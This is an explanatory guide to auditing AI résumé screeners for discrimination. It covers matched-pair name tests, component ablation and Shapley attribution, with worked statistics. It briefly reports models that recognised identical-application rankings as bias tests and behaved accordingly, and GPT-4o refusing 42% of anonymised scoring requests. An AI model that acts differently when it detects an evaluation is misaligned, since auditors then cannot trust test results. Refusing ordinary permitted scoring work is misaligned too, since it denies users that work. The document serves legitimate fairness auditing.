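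### Whether staff follow the scores equally

Suppose the invented employer's recruiters call 900 of the 1,800 people who passed screening in group A (50%) and 336 of the 840 in group B (40%). Then 15% of all applicants in group A and 8.4% in group B receive a call, and the ratio between the groups falls from 0.70 after screening to 0.56. The recruiters may not be responsible for the whole decline.

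That could be wrong, because recruiters can see the scores, and group B's scores might be lower even among applicants who passed. Suppose recruiters call 30% of people in a lower score band and 70% of people in a higher one, whichever group they belong to. If group A has 900 people in each band, they call 270 + 630 = 900. If group B has 630 in the lower band and 210 in the higher one, they call 189 + 147 = 336. The recruiters respond to the scores in the same way for both groups, so the further decline comes from the scores. If they called a smaller share of group B's applicants within each band, the recruiters would be adding a gap of their own, unless something else in the applications explained it.

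Where staff can also advance people below the cutoff, the investigator should count overrides in each direction. Two groups can both have a 10% override rate even if staff mostly advance low-scoring applicants from one group and reject high-scoring applicants from the other. Staff may often advance low-scoring applicants where applications are few. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier work in which recruiters shortlisted 18% to 31% of applicants ranked in the bottom half. They didn't know how pymetrics' customers used its recommendations, but thought employers very likely rejected people the software didn't recommend, because positions drew an average of 2,404 applications each.

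A low override rate doesn't prove that recruiters relied on the tool, since they might have made the same choices without it. The employer could test this by hiding the scores from them for a random sample of applications.

Such checks were impossible in Barcelona. The platform let staff filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters or keywords they used, whom the search excluded or why they left someone off a shortlist. The vendor also kept its ranking method secret. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the staff. The data included nobody aged 55 or over, although this group made up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Galdón-Clavell could not determine whether they had never registered, the search had excluded them or someone had removed them from the data.

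### How researchers separated these causes in online job adverts

Audits of online advertising have dealt with a very similar problem. The audience for a job advert depends on the advertiser's targeting, who is online, what rival advertisers bid and the platform's delivery algorithm, which predicts who will be interested. These audits are also relevant to the five points that come from the mix of jobs, because adverts affect who applies.

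In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran adverts for 11 types of job on Facebook with the same target audience, budget and timing, so they all faced the same competition. Facebook didn't report viewers' race, so the researchers targeted white voters in some parts of North Carolina and Black voters in others, and inferred race from location. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

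The researchers measured the effect of the ad market separately by running an identical Facebook advert with different budgets. The audience went from over 55% men at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest, probably because other advertisers bid more for women's attention. To test whether viewers' reactions caused the skew, the researchers also made stereotypically masculine and feminine pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. When the adverts targeted all US adults, the audience was about 60% male for the hidden masculine pictures and about 45% male for the hidden feminine ones. Viewers couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so this is strong evidence that Facebook's software was classifying the images automatically.

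*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) paired ads for jobs with similar requirements at companies with different workforces, because a platform could otherwise argue that its algorithm was matching people to jobs they were qualified for. One pair advertised for drivers at Domino's, where 98% were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women. The researchers ran three such pairs three times each on Facebook and LinkedIn. Facebook's delivery followed the existing imbalance in all nine runs. LinkedIn's showed a significant skew in only one, in the opposite direction, but LinkedIn withheld the location of many viewers, which the researchers needed to infer their sex.

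The same audit also tested how the advertiser's choice of objective affected the skew. The researchers first asked Facebook to find people likely to act on the advert. When they instead asked it to reach as many people as possible, the skew shrank but remained significant in seven of nine runs. Imana and colleagues attribute the remaining skew to the platform, though the advertiser's choice of objective may have added to the overall skew. An employer's settings in a résumé screener could be tested similarly.

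Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta, Facebook's owner, introduced a system that adjusts bids to bring a housing advert's audience closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. A later audit, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), ran 36 pairs of identical adverts and labelled one of each pair as housing, which switched the system on. With the system off, more than 10% of views in the 18 pairs that tested race would have had to move between groups to match the eligible audience. With it on, the figure was below 10% in all 18 pairs and below 5% in 15 of them.

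The two adverts in each pair had separate audiences so that they wouldn't compete with each other. The adverts might therefore have faced different competition from other advertisers, so the researchers repeated each test on three random audiences. They also estimated the eligible mix from the adverts that had the system on, which is a weakness because it makes those adverts look closer to the target.

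The raw audience figures avoid that circularity. The audience for a hair product advert was 60–65% Black with the system off and 43–44% Black when the advert was labelled as housing. Meta had also voluntarily extended the system to employment and credit adverts, but with those labels the audience was still 55–60% Black. An investigator who compares employers with a feature on and off should therefore check what the feature does at each employer when it is on.

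## Testing the system with matched inputs

In the hypothetical screener example, four points of the nine-point gap remain when we compare applicants for the same job. The screener may be reacting to signs of group membership, or the two groups' résumés may differ in other ways that affect the score. An investigator can distinguish these explanations with a matched-pair test, which runs the same file twice and changes only the signal of a protected trait. Any difference in the result then can't be due to qualifications.

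Economists used a similar method on human employers long before anyone tried it on language models. In a 2004 experiment, fictitious résumés with distinctively white names drew 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names (described in Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026). The experimenters couldn't send one employer the same résumé twice without arousing suspicion, but an investigator can do this with most automated screeners because they process each application separately.

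### Running the test

The investigator starts with a random sample of real applications that includes both groups and has the same mix of jobs as the applicant pool. Invented résumés are easier to obtain but may lack the details that the screener reacts to. The investigator then makes an A version and a B version of each file. Any name change has to be made everywhere, including in the email address, the file name and any quoted reference. Each group also needs many names, because a result from two or three could reflect peculiarities of those names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used at least 670 full names per group, each on no more than 12 résumés.

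Both versions go through the whole deployed system, with the same parser, prompt, document library and cutoff as a real application. Testing the base model with a short prompt written for the test can give a different result. Keita and colleagues cite experiments by Karvonen and Marks in which interview rates showed bias of up to 12 percentage points once the prompt contained realistic context. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested 80 versions of each résumé with different Indian names and found no overall effect on scores, but signs of differences for particular combinations of model and job. It recommends validating the model and the decision rule together for each job.

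The investigator should submit the two versions separately, because a model may recognise an obvious test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five current models to rank sets of four applications that were identical except for the name. The models tied them every time and, when asked what the request was for, described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are little evidence of how the models treat race. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models volunteered that description only 2% of the time.

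When a screener ranks applicants in batches, testers also need to shuffle the order in which the applicants are listed. Vohra and Ravikiran found that being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any they measured for race.

Finally, the investigator repeats the runs, because a borderline applicant's result can change by chance. Some repeats should compare runs of the same version of the file, to show how often this happens.

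### The arithmetic

Suppose the investigator makes 2,000 pairs from the invented screener's applications. In 110 pairs only the A version passes, and in 50 only the B version does. Both versions get the same result in the other 1,840 pairs, so the gap in pass rates is (110 − 50) ÷ 2,000, or 3.0 percentage points.

The standard error is √(110 + 50 − (110 − 50)² ÷ 2,000) ÷ 2,000, or about 0.63 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.8 to 4.2 points. Comparing two separate samples of 2,000 résumés, one from each group, would give a standard error of about 1.4 points, because the samples would also differ in quality by chance.

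McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues use, checks whether the two kinds of mismatch are equally likely. The statistic is (|110 − 50| − 1)² ÷ (110 + 50), or about 21.8, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Both calculations treat the pairs as independent, so the investigator has to allow for any résumé or job advert that several pairs share. Gao and colleagues used each job advert four times, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole adverts instead of individual pairs.

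Some of the 160 mismatches may be due to chance. In the earlier replay example, a tenth of applicants had a 50% chance of passing on any run. A sample of 2,000 would include about 200 such applicants, and running the A version against itself would produce about 100 mismatches, 50 in each direction. The 50 pairs in which only the B version passed would then be no evidence that the screener ever favours group B. Running each version five times and comparing the shares of passes would reduce the standard error to about 0.44 points in this example.

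A name can also affect results without producing a gap. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) found that changing the name altered the tone of models' résumé summaries, which made later hiring decisions less stable. If 80 pairs had gone each way, the gap would have been zero, but compared with a baseline of 50 each way, the name would still have changed the result for about 60 résumés.

A test that finds no gap only shows that any gap is probably small. With a standard error of 0.63 points, the invented test would detect a true effect of 1.8 points about 80% of the time and would usually miss an effect of 1 point. An investigator can check how small a gap a test can detect by planting a known bias in a copy of the system. When Vohra and Ravikiran planted a disparity of 0.50 in medical triage rankings, their test measured it as 0.48, but it couldn't distinguish disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

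For the invented screener, the changed signal accounts for about 3 points of the 4-point gap within jobs. That leaves 1 point for other differences between the files, though the interval runs from zero to about 2.2 points. The subtraction assumes that the signal has a similar effect on both groups' files, which the investigator can check by calculating the effect separately for each group.

The remaining point may reflect experience that the job requires, but it may also come from proxies, which are details that reveal a person's group without stating it. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that still contained subtle social and cultural clues. The models tended to rank the eight groups in a similar order, with agreement of 0.42 to 0.73 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement.

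### Choosing the signal

Every signal of a protected trait also conveys something else:

| Signal | Trait it can indicate | What else it may convey |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Sex, race or ethnicity | Social class, education, age, citizenship |
| Pronoun or title | Sex | Marriage ("Mrs"); possibly age or politics, if the applicant states pronouns |
| College | Race, religion or sex | Prestige, quality of training, region |
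| Address | Race or ethnicity | Income, length of commute |

A name is usually the best detail to change because nearly every application has one and it isn't a qualification. If the college is changed instead, the result is much harder to interpret, since an employer may have a legitimate reason to prefer one degree to another. Even names can be ambiguous. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for hiring, lending and medical triage, warns that a Hispanic name may also suggest that someone was born abroad.

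Different signals of the same trait can produce conflicting results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels as signals of race in requests for medical, salary and legal advice. Names from different lists changed the answers in almost the same way, with a correlation of about 0.99, but the effects of dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with those of the other signals. When GPT-5.2 gave legal advice, Black users appeared to get more favourable answers under some signals and less favourable answers under others. The study did not test job applications, but its results are a good reason to repeat a test with a second signal before drawing conclusions about a whole group.

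Changing several signals together makes the test more realistic but harder to interpret. Keita and colleagues gave each of 2,484 résumés a name, title, pronouns and stereotypical descriptions, such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. Five models estimated average salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. The researchers then kept the descriptions the same for 300 résumés and changed only the name, title and pronouns. Where this had a detectable effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. An investigator who wants to know how a screener reacts to women's names should therefore keep the descriptions the same.

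### Recent tests disagree on who benefits

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models in Japanese. They took 60 American résumés from finance and healthcare, had a language model convert them to the standard Japanese format, and submitted each under 12 men's and 12 women's names, all with the surname Sato. Women's names raised the overall score by 0.162 points on a scale of 1 to 10, although women hold only about 11% of managerial posts in Japan.

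An instruction to disregard the applicant's name and gender did not significantly reduce the difference. The estimated change was −0.023 points, with a 95% interval from −0.068 to 0.021. The researchers tried only one wording, so a different instruction might work better.

Removing the names had a much larger effect, reducing the difference by 0.135 points from the 0.139 estimated in this part of the analysis. But this result was inevitable, because without names the male and female versions were identical. In a real applicant pool, men's and women's résumés would still differ in other ways, so removing names might reduce the difference much less. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

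Gao and colleagues found that the direction of racial bias depended on the model. They ran 24,024 pairs of applications for entry-level American jobs through each of 14 models. The 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo advanced applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. It advanced only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs, and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The 13 newer models either showed no clear difference or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points. They suggest that developers' later efforts to train models to behave well reversed the bias, but they didn't test this explanation.

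Vohra and Ravikiran found that shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points, which was within the margin of error. None of their 36 planned comparisons in hiring, lending and triage was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

Results also depend on which outcome is tested. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that older models were more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but most of them offered women less pay. An employer that uses one tool for both hiring and pay decisions should test each separately. None of these results can replace a test of a particular screener, because the researchers wrote their own prompts and did not use a commercial product.

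### Objections to changing one trait

If a screener marks down a distinctively Black name, it may be reacting to the poverty it associates with the name rather than to race. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their design can't separate the two. *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023) partly addresses this problem with a field experiment on human employers that used 76 first names. Race and sex explained nearly all the variation in employers' response rates across names. If class explained the results, the rates should have varied among names of the same race and sex, since some sound more middle-class than others.

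That evidence can't rule out an association with poverty that all the distinctively Black names share, and a language model may distinguish between names more finely than employers do. An investigator could add pairs of names that suggest different classes but the same race. But the result for the applicant is the same whichever association caused it.

Some philosophers and legal scholars object that a profile altered in only one trait may not describe a real person. *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020) argues that one cannot switch sex while holding everything else fixed, because social relations and meanings make up the category itself. For example, a woman whose résumé lists 20 years as a construction site manager may have overcome obstacles that a man with the same résumé never faced, so identical résumés need not describe equally able people. *The Use and Misuse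 of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that such comparisons may depend on an incoherent theory of what race is.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that these tests change a signal of race, not race itself. In Weinberger's imaginary society, commoners step off the pavement for Royals, who wear capes. Dressing a commoner in a cape doesn't make them a Royal or explain why Royals have privileges, but it is a good test of whether people treat Royals differently, as long as the cape is a reliable sign of royalty.

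This reply works well for a screener whose only input is text. If changing the name changes the result, the screener is responding to the name, whatever race or sex ultimately is. But the test can't establish that identical records deserve identical scores, which is partly a moral judgement. In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that researchers often leave their assumptions about such questions unstated.

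In practice, the most serious limitation of matched pairs is that they miss disparate impact caused by neutral criteria. If the invented screener penalises career breaks, the A and B versions of a résumé with a break lose the same number of points, and the test shows no difference. Weinberger accepts that discrimination through proxies, such as redlining, is more complicated than the kind that changing a name can test.

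The investigator can instead make pairs that differ only in the neutral criterion. Suppose a career break lowers an applicant's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, whatever their name, and 15% of group B's résumés contain one, compared with 10% of group A's. The penalty would add 20 × (0.15 − 0.10), or 1 point, to the gap, explaining all of the remaining point. The 3 points from the name look like disparate treatment, while the point from career breaks would raise a question of disparate impact.

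### Passing a test and still discriminating

A system can also pass a fairness test because the test measured the wrong thing. For example, in a résumé case study, Zollo and colleagues had GPT-4o write 250 résumés for a social work job, then made four versions of each, with a typical white, Black, Asian or Hispanic name. Five small models summarised the résumés. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a common measure of how closely a text's wording matches a reference, and each model's scores differed by no more than 0.02 between groups.

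Another language model then acted as a hiring manager who read only the summaries. Llama-2-7B's summaries had the highest ROUGE score, but the simulated manager using them interviewed white applicants at a rate about 5 percentage points higher than Black or Hispanic applicants. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap between groups was under 2 points. This is a strong argument for measuring the final decision instead of the quality of an intermediate text, although the simulation doesn't show how human recruiters would react.

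The other three case studies concern chatbots and image generators, but the same problems could affect a screener. In one, seven models each wrote 1,000 question templates designed to provoke offensive answers about women. Llama3-8B ranked worst of four chatbots on the full set of questions, but best on Mistral-7B's alone. Testing a screener with only one job description or a handful of names could be just as misleading.

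In one study, Gemma-2-9B seemed less prone than Gemma-2-2B to give toxic answers about gay people when each question stood alone, but more prone when the question followed several ordinary exchanges. A hiring tool that chats with applicants before scoring them therefore needs a test that includes the whole conversation.

The last case study varied a setting that users of an image generator can adjust. At the lowest value, pictures of white, Black, Asian and Latina women received similar scores for sexual content, but at higher values the scores for Latina women rose sharply. A vendor's test of a screener at its default settings may likewise be poor evidence of how the screener behaves after an employer customises it.

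### Where the three points could come from

Three points of the gap must arise inside the invented screener, because the matched pairs rule out the applicants' qualifications and the recruiters as causes. The pairs don't show which component is responsible, since the parser, the search program, the prompt, the fine-tuning or the base model could each produce the same counts of 110 and 50. Finding the responsible component requires changing the components instead of the résumés.

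## Removing and swapping components to find the source

To trace the invented screener's three-point matched-pair gap to a component, an investigator changes one component, runs the same 2,000 pairs again and measures how the gap changes. The change can be an ablation, which removes or neutralises the component, or a swap, which replaces it with another of its kind, such as a different base model.

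According to Neumann and Singh, researchers studying individual components mostly change one and leave the others alone. This takes few tests, but it can badly misjudge an interaction, an effect that two components have together but neither has alone. A full factorial design tests every combination instead. Three components, each either in place or neutralised, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions to test, and ten components give 1,024.

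The three components are fine-tuning (F), the prompt (P) and retrieval (R). Suppose the vendor prompts the model to prefer applicants who resemble the employer's successful staff, and the employer's library contains profiles of those staff, most of whom have names typical of group A.

### What to put in a component's place

Removing a component outright can break the system. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested every combination of five sets of instructions that developers add to language models, covering planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that required looking up facts, every version without tool use scored below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the tool instructions also told the model how to submit an answer, which Liu acknowledges partly explains the low scores.

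A screener's prompt includes the request for a score out of 100, so a version with no prompt might return no score. A neutral prompt therefore keeps the task, the job description and the output format, and drops only the instructions under suspicion. It should also be about as long as the original, so that a difference in length doesn't affect the comparison. The exact wording can also matter. When Liu wrote the instructions in three equivalent ways, the rankings of six versions agreed only weakly, with correlations of 0.14 to 0.49. The investigator should therefore write several neutral prompts before seeing any results, then report the range of results.

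For retrieval, the investigator can empty the library to test the effect of having documents at all, or include equal numbers of profiles from each group to test the effect of the mix. If the gap shrinks with an empty library but not with a balanced one, the shortage of group B profiles is probably not the cause. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) compares no retrieval with retrieval from stereotypical documents, anti-stereotypical documents and the full collection.

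Removing the retrieved documents can also change whether the model answers. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the Gemma and Mistral models often refused to respond without retrieved documents, but did so much less often with them. An investigator who excluded refusals would be comparing different sets of applicants.

The natural replacement for a fine-tuned model is the base model it came from. If the base model can't produce usable scores, the vendor can fine-tune it on the same old résumés with the decisions changed so that they no longer differ between groups.

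If the neutral prompt raised everyone's score by 20 points, nearly all the files would pass the cutoff and the gap would shrink, even if the model still marked down group B as much as before. The investigator can prevent this by resetting the cutoff for each version so that the same share of files passes. Results at the original cutoff are also worth reporting because they estimate what would have happened if the employer had changed only that component.

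### Eight versions of the screener

Suppose the tests of the invented screener give these gaps:

| Components in place | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| F | 1.0 |
| P | 1.0 |
| R | 0.5 |
| F and P | 1.5 |
| F and R | 1.0 |
| P and R | 2.5 |
| F, P and R | 3.0 |

Without the three components, the base model still produces a gap of 0.5 points with a neutral prompt and an empty library. The parser stays the same throughout, so the 0.5 points include anything it contributes. The three components together add the other 2.5 points.

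If an investigator starts without fine-tuning, the prompt or retrieval and then tests each one alone, fine-tuning adds 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, the prompt adds 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and retrieval adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. These effects total 1.0, which leaves 1.5 of the 2.5 points unexplained.

An investigator who started with the full screener and removed one component at a time, leaving the others in place, would get a very different answer. Removing fine-tuning reduces the gap by 3.0 − 2.5 = 0.5 points, removing the prompt by 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 points, and removing retrieval by 3.0 − 1.5 = 1.5 points. These reductions add up to 4.0 points, more than the whole 3.0-point gap.

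The discrepancy comes from the interaction between the prompt and retrieval. Alone, the prompt adds 0.5 points to the baseline gap of 0.5 and retrieval adds none, so together they would produce a gap of 1.0 if they didn't interact. The actual gap is 2.5, so the interaction adds 1.5 points. The prompt's instruction to prefer people like the current staff has little effect without the retrieved profiles, which have no effect without the instruction. Adding components one at a time misses the 1.5 points, while removing them one at a time counts them twice. Fine-tuning adds 0.5 points in every combination, so it doesn't interact with the other components.

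A Shapley value gives each component its average contribution over all the orders in which someone could add the components. Three components have six possible orders:

| Order | F adds | P adds | R adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, P, R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| F, R, P | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| P, F, R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| P, R, F | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| R, F, P | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| R, P, F | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

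In the first row, for example, fine-tuning raises the gap from 0.5 to 1.0, the prompt then raises it to 1.5, and retrieval raises it to 3.0. The averages always add up to 2.5 points because the contributions in each row do. In effect, the method gives the prompt and retrieval what each adds alone, plus half of their interaction (0.75 points).

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions summarised in *Compositional RL* (2026): the shares add up to the total, interchangeable components get equal shares, a component that never changes the result gets nothing, and when two problems are combined, each component's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

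### How precise the shares are

Each gap in the table is an estimate. Suppose that each has a standard error of 0.63 points, as in the matched-pair test, and that the eight errors are independent. Fine-tuning's share is a weighted average of four differences:

⅓(F − none) + ⅙(FP − P) + ⅙(FR − R) + ⅓(FPR − PR)

Four of the eight gaps have a weight of ⅓ and four have a weight of ⅙, ignoring signs. The squares of the weights add up to 4/9 + 4/36, or 5/9, so the standard error of fine-tuning's share is 0.63 × √(5/9), or about 0.47 points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 1.4, so the test can't rule out fine-tuning having no effect. The prompt's share has the same standard error and an interval of about 0.3 to 2.2. Averaged over the versions with and without fine-tuning, the interaction has a larger standard error of about 0.89 points, so even an estimate of 1.5 is not clearly different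 from zero.

Running the same pairs through all eight versions can make these estimates more precise. If the sample happens to include many résumés on which a name makes a large difference, the gaps in several versions will be too large, and much of that error cancels out when the investigator subtracts one gap from another. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75 between every two versions, the standard error of fine-tuning's share would halve to about 0.23.

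The random variation between runs doesn't cancel out. In the earlier example where a tenth of applicants pass or fail by chance, it accounts for about 63% of the variance in each gap, so reusing the pairs could reduce the standard error only to about 0.37. Running every file five times in every version could reduce it to about 0.17 at best.

The whole test needs 32,000 model calls (2,000 pairs × 2 files × 8 versions), which would cost $320 at an assumed price of one cent a call. Running each call five times would take 160,000 calls. Getting the vendor's cooperation is likely to be harder than covering the cost.

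### Factorial tests and related methods in practice

Liu's experiment was a full factorial test on language models, although it measured accuracy instead of bias. Liu ran all 32 combinations of five components on 100 questions each from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. On the model Llama-3.1-8B, the Shapley values were 0.177 for tool use, 0.028 for structured reasoning, 0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning. Apart from rounding, they add up to the difference between the full system's score of 0.210 and the bare model's 0.047.

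A negative value means the component lowered the score on average. In a bias investigation, an instruction to ignore names might have a negative value because it narrowed the gap. The other components' shares would then add up to more than 100% of the net gap, which is one reason to report points instead of percentages.

Liu also found components whose effect changed direction depending on which others were present. Adding structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the score by 0.068, but adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised it by 0.094. Liu concludes that choosing components one at a time is unreliable. None of the 20 largest anomalies of this kind was individually significant after correction for the number of tests, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. One version in the example scored 0.254 in the original run but averaged 0.170 over ten runs.

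Another of Liu's examples conflicts with the published results. On GSM8K, a set of maths problems, tool use with reflection scored 33%, and adding structured reasoning gave the best result, 43%. Liu reports that someone who started with tool use would stop there, at 22%, because every single addition lowered accuracy. On HotpotQA, adding up the components' separate effects also explained 91.6% of the variation between the 32 versions. Interactions as large as the invented screener's may therefore be unusual, though an investigator can't know this without testing for them.

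A related method attributes a change in performance to changes in the data instead of the software. In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022) use a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others, to list what might have changed between two settings, such as patients' ages or the relationship between age and vital signs. For every combination of changes, they estimate how the model would perform if only those changes had happened. They do this without new data for each combination by giving more weight to existing records that resemble the new setting. From these estimates, they calculate a Shapley value for each change.

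In one test, the researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it to hospitals in the South. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew age was part of the problem. The model's Brier score, which measures the error in predicted probabilities, was 0.0366 worse in the South. The method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5%, to the difference in age. When the researchers retrained the model with more older patients, its performance in the South improved by 10.8% and the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

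The successful repair is good evidence that the method had found a real cause, but it doesn't confirm the 29.5% figure, because nobody knew the true contribution of age. The method also requires the correct causal graph and data on every variable in it, which would be hard for an employer to provide. With those, an investigator could study why a screener became less accurate when a new employer adopted it, and perhaps adapt the method to study a change in the outcome gap.

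More recent work addresses fairness and the amount of computation required. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) divides a measure of performance between groups, then between input features, and provides statistical tests for the differences. For a screener, this might show that years of experience contributed more to the gap than education did, but not whether the prompt or the fine-tuning was responsible. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a method that uses the structure of a completed run, and compares it with Shapley values in a medical system of three agents. Those agents were designed to work independently, so even if the two methods agreed, that would not show that the new one can handle a prompt and a library that interact.

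### Swapping the base model

All eight versions of the invented screener use the same base model, so comparing them can't show how much the gap depends on the base model. To find out, the vendor repeats the fine-tuning on another company's base model, keeps the prompt and library the same, and runs the 2,000 pairs again. Suppose the gap falls from 3.0 points to 0.6.

The comparison model should be one the vendor could realistically have used at the time, with similar abilities and a similar price. Researchers sometimes choose one for convenience. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, divided an AI agent into four modules and tested all 16 combinations of a default model and a test model. They chose Llama3-8b-instruct as the default because it was open, light and moderately successful. That is sensible for a benchmark that compares models' skills, but a provider could reasonably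 object to having its product judged against that model. The vendor should also repeat the fine-tuning several times, because chance in training might make a single run unusual.

The provider's share of the gap now depends on the comparison. Without the vendor's and employer's additions, 0.5 of the 3.0 points remain, which puts the provider's share at 17%. Swapping in another base model removes 2.4 points, which puts it at 80%. The additions seem to account for 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 points, or 83%. The 80% and the 83% each correctly measure the effect of one change, but they can't be shares of one total because they add up to more than 100%.

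They overlap because most of the gap appears only when the original base model and the additions are used together. The instruction and the profiles strongly affect the original model but barely affect the comparison model. Liu's results contain a similar reversal. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the score by 0.072 with Llama-3.1-8B and raised it by 0.072 with the larger Llama-3.1-70B. However, Liu ran the larger model only once, and the two models also differed in other ways.

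Lawyers test for this kind of cause by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court majority explained that Title VII uses this test, called but-for causation, in which a court imagines altering a single factor and asks whether the result would have been different. An event can have several but-for causes. If one driver runs a red light and another fails to signal a turn, the collision may depend on both.

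By this test, the provider's model and the additions are both but-for causes of most of the invented gap, since changing either would have nearly eliminated it. Neither company can refute the evidence about its own component, the vendor's prompt or the provider's model, by showing that the other component also contributed. *Bostock* was about whether employees' sex was a cause of their dismissal, so it offers a way to reason about causes, not a rule for dividing liability between software companies. But it does hold that an employer can't escape liability just by citing another factor that contributed.

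A Shapley value still depends on the choice of baseline. Suppose the comparison model has a gap of 0.4 points without the additions and 0.6 with them, while the original model has gaps of 0.5 and 3.0. Switching to the original model then adds 0.1 points without the additions and 2.4 with them, an average of 1.25. The additions contribute 0.2 points with the comparison model and 2.5 with the original, an average of 1.35. The provider's share is 1.25 of the total 2.6 points, or 48%. If the vendor had instead picked a comparison model with a gap of 0.4 without the additions and 2.8 with them, the provider's share for the same screener would be 0.15 of 2.6 points, or 6%.

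An investigator should therefore name the replacement whenever reporting a percentage, because "the provider caused 80% of the gap" is not meaningful without it. The provider can check and dispute a more specific claim, such as "replacing the base model with model X, after the same fine-tuning, would have reduced the gap from 3.0 points to 0.6."

### Whether Shapley values measure responsibility

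Some researchers want to use Shapley values to divide blame as well as effects. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) proposes that a group's members should share all of its blame, that interchangeable members should get equal shares, and that a member's share shouldn't fall unless the member's contributions fall. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three conditions.

A party can contribute to a harm without being at fault. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) notes that someone who contributes more to a shared task may get more of the blame, which can seem unfair. In the invented screener, the prompt contributes the most to the harm, but the vendor may have had no way of knowing that nearly all of the employer's profiles were from group A.

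In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) offer a reply from injury law. They let a judge give the parties different weights to reflect negligence or misconduct. Whatever the weights, each party pays at least for the harm it would have caused alone and at most for the harm its absence would have prevented. They argue that this matches the two steps in an influential American restatement of injury law, which divides damages first by causation and then by responsibility.

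For the invented screener, those limits are the results of adding and removing components one at a time. The prompt's share must be between 0.5 and 2.0 points, retrieval's must be between 0 and 1.5, and fine-tuning's is exactly 0.5. Only the 1.5-point interaction is open to argument. If a judge considered the vendor twice as much at fault for it as the employer, the prompt would get 1.0 of those points and retrieval 0.5, for totals of 1.5 and 0.5. This reply is persuasive, but the main point still stands, because no test of the software can supply the weights.

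*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) measures how close each cause is to being decisive, rather than dividing the total among the causes. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five voters would have to switch before any remaining vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so the degree is 1. Blame also depends on what a person knew, so a vendor that couldn't have known about the profiles would get less blame.

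This measure fits the intuition that several parties can each be fully responsible, but it requires a yes-or-no outcome, so the result can depend on the threshold. If the question is why the hypothetical gap is at least 2 points, the prompt and retrieval each have a degree of responsibility of 1 and fine-tuning has 0. If the threshold is 2.75 points, all three have a degree of 1. The measure can also ignore relevant differences. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example in which player 3 could have produced the result with either player 1 or player 2. All three players get a degree of ½, although player 3 is part of both pairs.

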